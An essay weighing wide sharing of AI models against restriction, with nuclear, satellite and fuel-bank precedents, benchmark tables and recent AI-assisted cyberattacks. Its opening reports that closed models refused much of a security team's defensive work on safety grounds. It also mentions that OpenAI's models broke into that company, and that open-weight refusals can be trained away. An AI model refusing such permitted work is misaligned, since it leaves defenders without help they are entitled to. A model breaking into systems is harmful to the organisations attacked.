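Supporters of wide sharing also argue that it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one way in, but defenders have to protect every hospital, school and small company, and vetted-access schemes like Project Glasswing will never reach most of these. Closed models can also refuse to help the defenders who do have access. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Hugging Face's security team turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable after OpenAI's models broke into the company in July. Those models refused much of the work on safety grounds,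 so the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Sharing also benefits science and business. A researcher who has a model's weights can study it, change it and repeat an experiment years after the developer has withdrawn the product. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records abroad. Restriction also does harm that is hard to see, such as preventing the discovery of a treatment.

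Companies and governments don't want to depend on a few suppliers. Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask above all for continuity, because access to a closed model can end without warning. Mistral profits from that worry, but the June shutdown showed that the worry is reasonable.

The last argument is that sharing AI widely would help keep power from concentrating. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, warned that the dominant approach to AI tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. The strongest form of the argument is that rulers have always needed workers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but a small group whose AI systems did that work would no longer need them. If many people had capable AI, they could compete with such a group and expose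 what it was doing.

### What exactly would be shared?

These arguments support different kinds of sharing, which carry different risks.

| What the holder shares | What the recipient can do | Main risk | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Run and alter the model without permission | Anyone can remove the safeguards | No |
| Cheap hosted access | Use the model under the host's rules | The host cuts off users, or users copy the model by distillation | Yes, at once |
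| Shared compute | Train and run models on someone else's chips | The recipient trains a dangerous model | The chips, but not models already trained |
| Shared revenue | Spend the money on anything | The payments stop, and the recipient still depends on others for AI | Future payments only |

Cheap hosted access delivers most of the economic benefit and lets the host stop misuse, but users still depend on the host. Sharing compute builds local skills. India's government, for instance, subsidises chip time for Indian startups and universities. Sharing revenue spreads no dangerous capability. A developer could promise in advance to pay part of any extraordinary profits into an international fund, but recipient countries would have no say over the technology and little power to enforce the promise.

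### Atoms for Peace

The largest earlier attempt to share a dangerous technology began in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency. The agency would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming, and the donations would leave less uranium for bombs. Congress changed the law the next year, and the United States soon began supplying other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. Over the following decades it exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, mostly as reactor fuel.

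The programme did much to create today's inspection system. The IAEA grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, though it never became the large uranium bank he described. Countries that received American reactors generally had to promise to use them peacefully and accept inspections, at first by American officials and later by the agency. Many governments were therefore used to inspectors before the Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections.

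Sharing also helped India towards its 1974 nuclear test. Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. The United States also trained more than 1,100 Indian nuclear scientists and engineers, and it had declassified the chemical process that India used to separate the plutonium. India had promised both suppliers peaceful use, but neither had a right to inspect, and India called the test a peaceful explosion.

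The help South Africa received was mainly knowledge. American laboratories trained South African scientists, and in the 1970s the head of South Africa's atomic energy board credited that training with much of the country's progress. The Safari-1 reactor was under safeguards and did not supply the uranium for the bombs.

The United States could stop sending fuel, as it did to South Africa in the 1970s, but it could not take back the training it had given or the chemistry it had published. Even a safeguarded reactor could give a country a stated reason to enrich uranium decades later. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor the United States had supplied in 1967.

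### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India and South Africa might have built bombs without American help, so researchers have looked for a pattern across many countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, raised the likelihood.

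But suppliers did not choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that they mostly acted for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally. Strategically useful countries often have dangerous enemies, which gives them their own reasons to want a bomb.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries face a serious threat and half of those 20 seek a bomb, while only 5 percent of the other 80 do. Aid has no effect on whether a country seeks one. If suppliers help 16 of the threatened countries and 20 of the others, 9 of the 36 recipients will seek a bomb, or 25 percent, compared with 5 of the 64 countries without aid, or about 8 percent. Aid would appear to triple the risk. Fuhrmann adjusted for threats that researchers can measure, such as military disputes. But no study can fully adjust for ambitions that governments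 kept secret, and a government that already wanted a bomb would also have sought more civilian help.

In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's own research attributes the danger more narrowly to help with bomb design, enrichment or plutonium separation. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a country more able to build a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

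The two findings can both be right, because Miller studied national power programmes, whereas Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those for research and training. Together they suggest that civilian help reliably increased a country's technical capability, but its effect on whether the country built a bomb depended on the kind of help, the recipient's enemies and how much outsiders could see. Publishing a model's weights does badly by this standard, because the developer does not choose the recipients, cannot see what they do and has no continuing supply to withhold.

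### Sharing a service but keeping the technology

Two international arrangements gave countries something useful without teaching them how to make it. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran communications satellites that its members owned jointly. Each member's share and vote depended largely on how much it used the system. The United States began with a 61 percent share, which fell as other members used the satellites more. When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, it had more than 140 member countries.

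The United States supported Intelsat partly to discourage rival systems, and from 1965 its policy was to withhold technology that would help other countries build them. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States insisted that the satellites be experimental and not compete with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Sharing the service satisfied most countries, but not those that could afford to build an alternative.

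The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan addresses a different fear, that a supplier will cut off a country's reactor fuel for political reasons. Since 2019 it has held up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large power reactor. Donors gave about $150 million to set it up. A country in good standing with inspectors can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails, so it has less need for an enrichment plant that could also make bomb material. Developing countries had feared they would have to give up the right to enrich, but the final rules do not require this. No country is known to have used the bank, which may mean that the market already supplies fuel reliably or that one reactor load is too little to change any country's plans.

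An AI equivalent of Intelsat would be a jointly owned host in which users had votes and no single government could switch off the model. A reserve like the fuel bank would be harder to maintain for AI than for uranium, which keeps for decades, because a stored model would fall behind within months unless developers kept replacing it.

### How good are open models now?

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published comparisons on 1 December when it released Ergo, its own open-weight model. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

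| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public software test | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private software test | Ergo, 65.4 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, a public test | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
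| Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's private test of very long tasks | Ergo, 20.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

Open models have caught up on some coding tests but remain far behind on science and very long tasks. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models, on both of Amazon's private tests. Amazon has an interest in these results, and scores depend on testing methods. Amazon measured Mistral Large 4 at 30 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mistral announced 41 percent.

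These scores weaken the argument that sharing AI protects against concentrated power. A free model as good as last year's best can protect a company from being cut off, but it gives much less protection against a group that has the strongest models and the chips to run millions of copies.

Recent releases also show how little control developers keep over the models they share. Ergo's licence lets people modify and redistribute the model if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*), but a criminal can ignore the policy. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Mistral trained the model on 4,000 advanced chips, but a compressed version runs on four (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so inspectors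 who watched only large data centres would miss most of the people using it.

According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October and published the weights about three weeks later, after tests by developers, security specialists and government authorities. The preview was a useful precaution because a developer that finds a serious problem at that stage can still withhold the weights.

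### Attackers with cheap models

Criminals are already using open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to hosted models without permission. Martin does not say how many attacks used each, so the rise cannot be blamed on open weights alone.

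The NCSC found that the attacks used no new weaknesses. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by humans, but easy to detect, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports spending on defence, but it is less reassuring for organisations that have neglected ordinary security for years.

Defenders have also gained. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. But fixing a flaw does not protect a hospital until it installs the update. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI agent try anything, but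 a hospital has to ask who approves the change and what might stop working. Chismon expects AI to favour attackers in the short term.

### Resilience or restriction?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm no matter who has the models. They regard resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which would leave time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and make society more fragile, because everyone comes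 to depend on a few companies.

Supporters of restriction answer that a model can be released in minutes, long before society can build resilience to it, which takes years. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. On 1 December the NCSC warned of another jump in ability, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that the test contained no planted flaw. If open models again trail by four to seven months, anyone could download a model with similar ability by about the middle of 2027. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects more broadly that superintelligent AI could bring changes unlike those of any earlier technology. If so, past rates of adaptation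 would be a poor guide to how quickly society could adapt to it.

The two approaches depend on each other more than this dispute suggests. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in many systems some months before an open model can exploit it. If, to use invented figures, owners repair 30 percent of the remaining systems each month, 24 percent are still exposed after four months and 8 percent after seven. If they repair only 5 percent a month, 81 percent are still exposed after four months and 70 percent after seven. A delay therefore helps very little unless owners make repairs quickly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake.

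The balance also varies by capability. For finding software flaws, defenders can use the same model as attackers and can fix a flaw permanently, so it is defensible to release a model in stages, with defenders getting access first. For biological weapons, one successful attack could kill a great many people, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, however quickly AI designs it. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders. But if tests showed that a model greatly reduced the skill needed, publishing its weights would be an irreversible mistake, whereas a company that hosted the model instead could block dangerous requests. For translation, teaching or routine office work, misuse does limited harm, so there is little reason to restrict a model that has no more dangerous capabilities.

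The decision to share or restrict is hardest for AI that can automate AI research. Sharing it would reduce the leader's advantage, but it would also put more developers in the race and make any later limit harder to enforce.

### Demands from China and developing countries

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored it. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power.

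China has its own reasons to support wide sharing. The 2024 resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which is also an argument against American chip controls. Open models also bring Chinese companies foreign users. But developing countries can want what China offers without trusting its motives. Many remember that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them help with peaceful technology and that suppliers later tightened the conditions.

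These countries differ in what they could use. India has the engineers and data centres to adapt an open model for its own languages. A poorer country may have no computer able to run a model with a trillion parameters, so it would have to rent chips from foreign companies even if the weights were free. Cheap hosted access or a share of the computing power would help it sooner.
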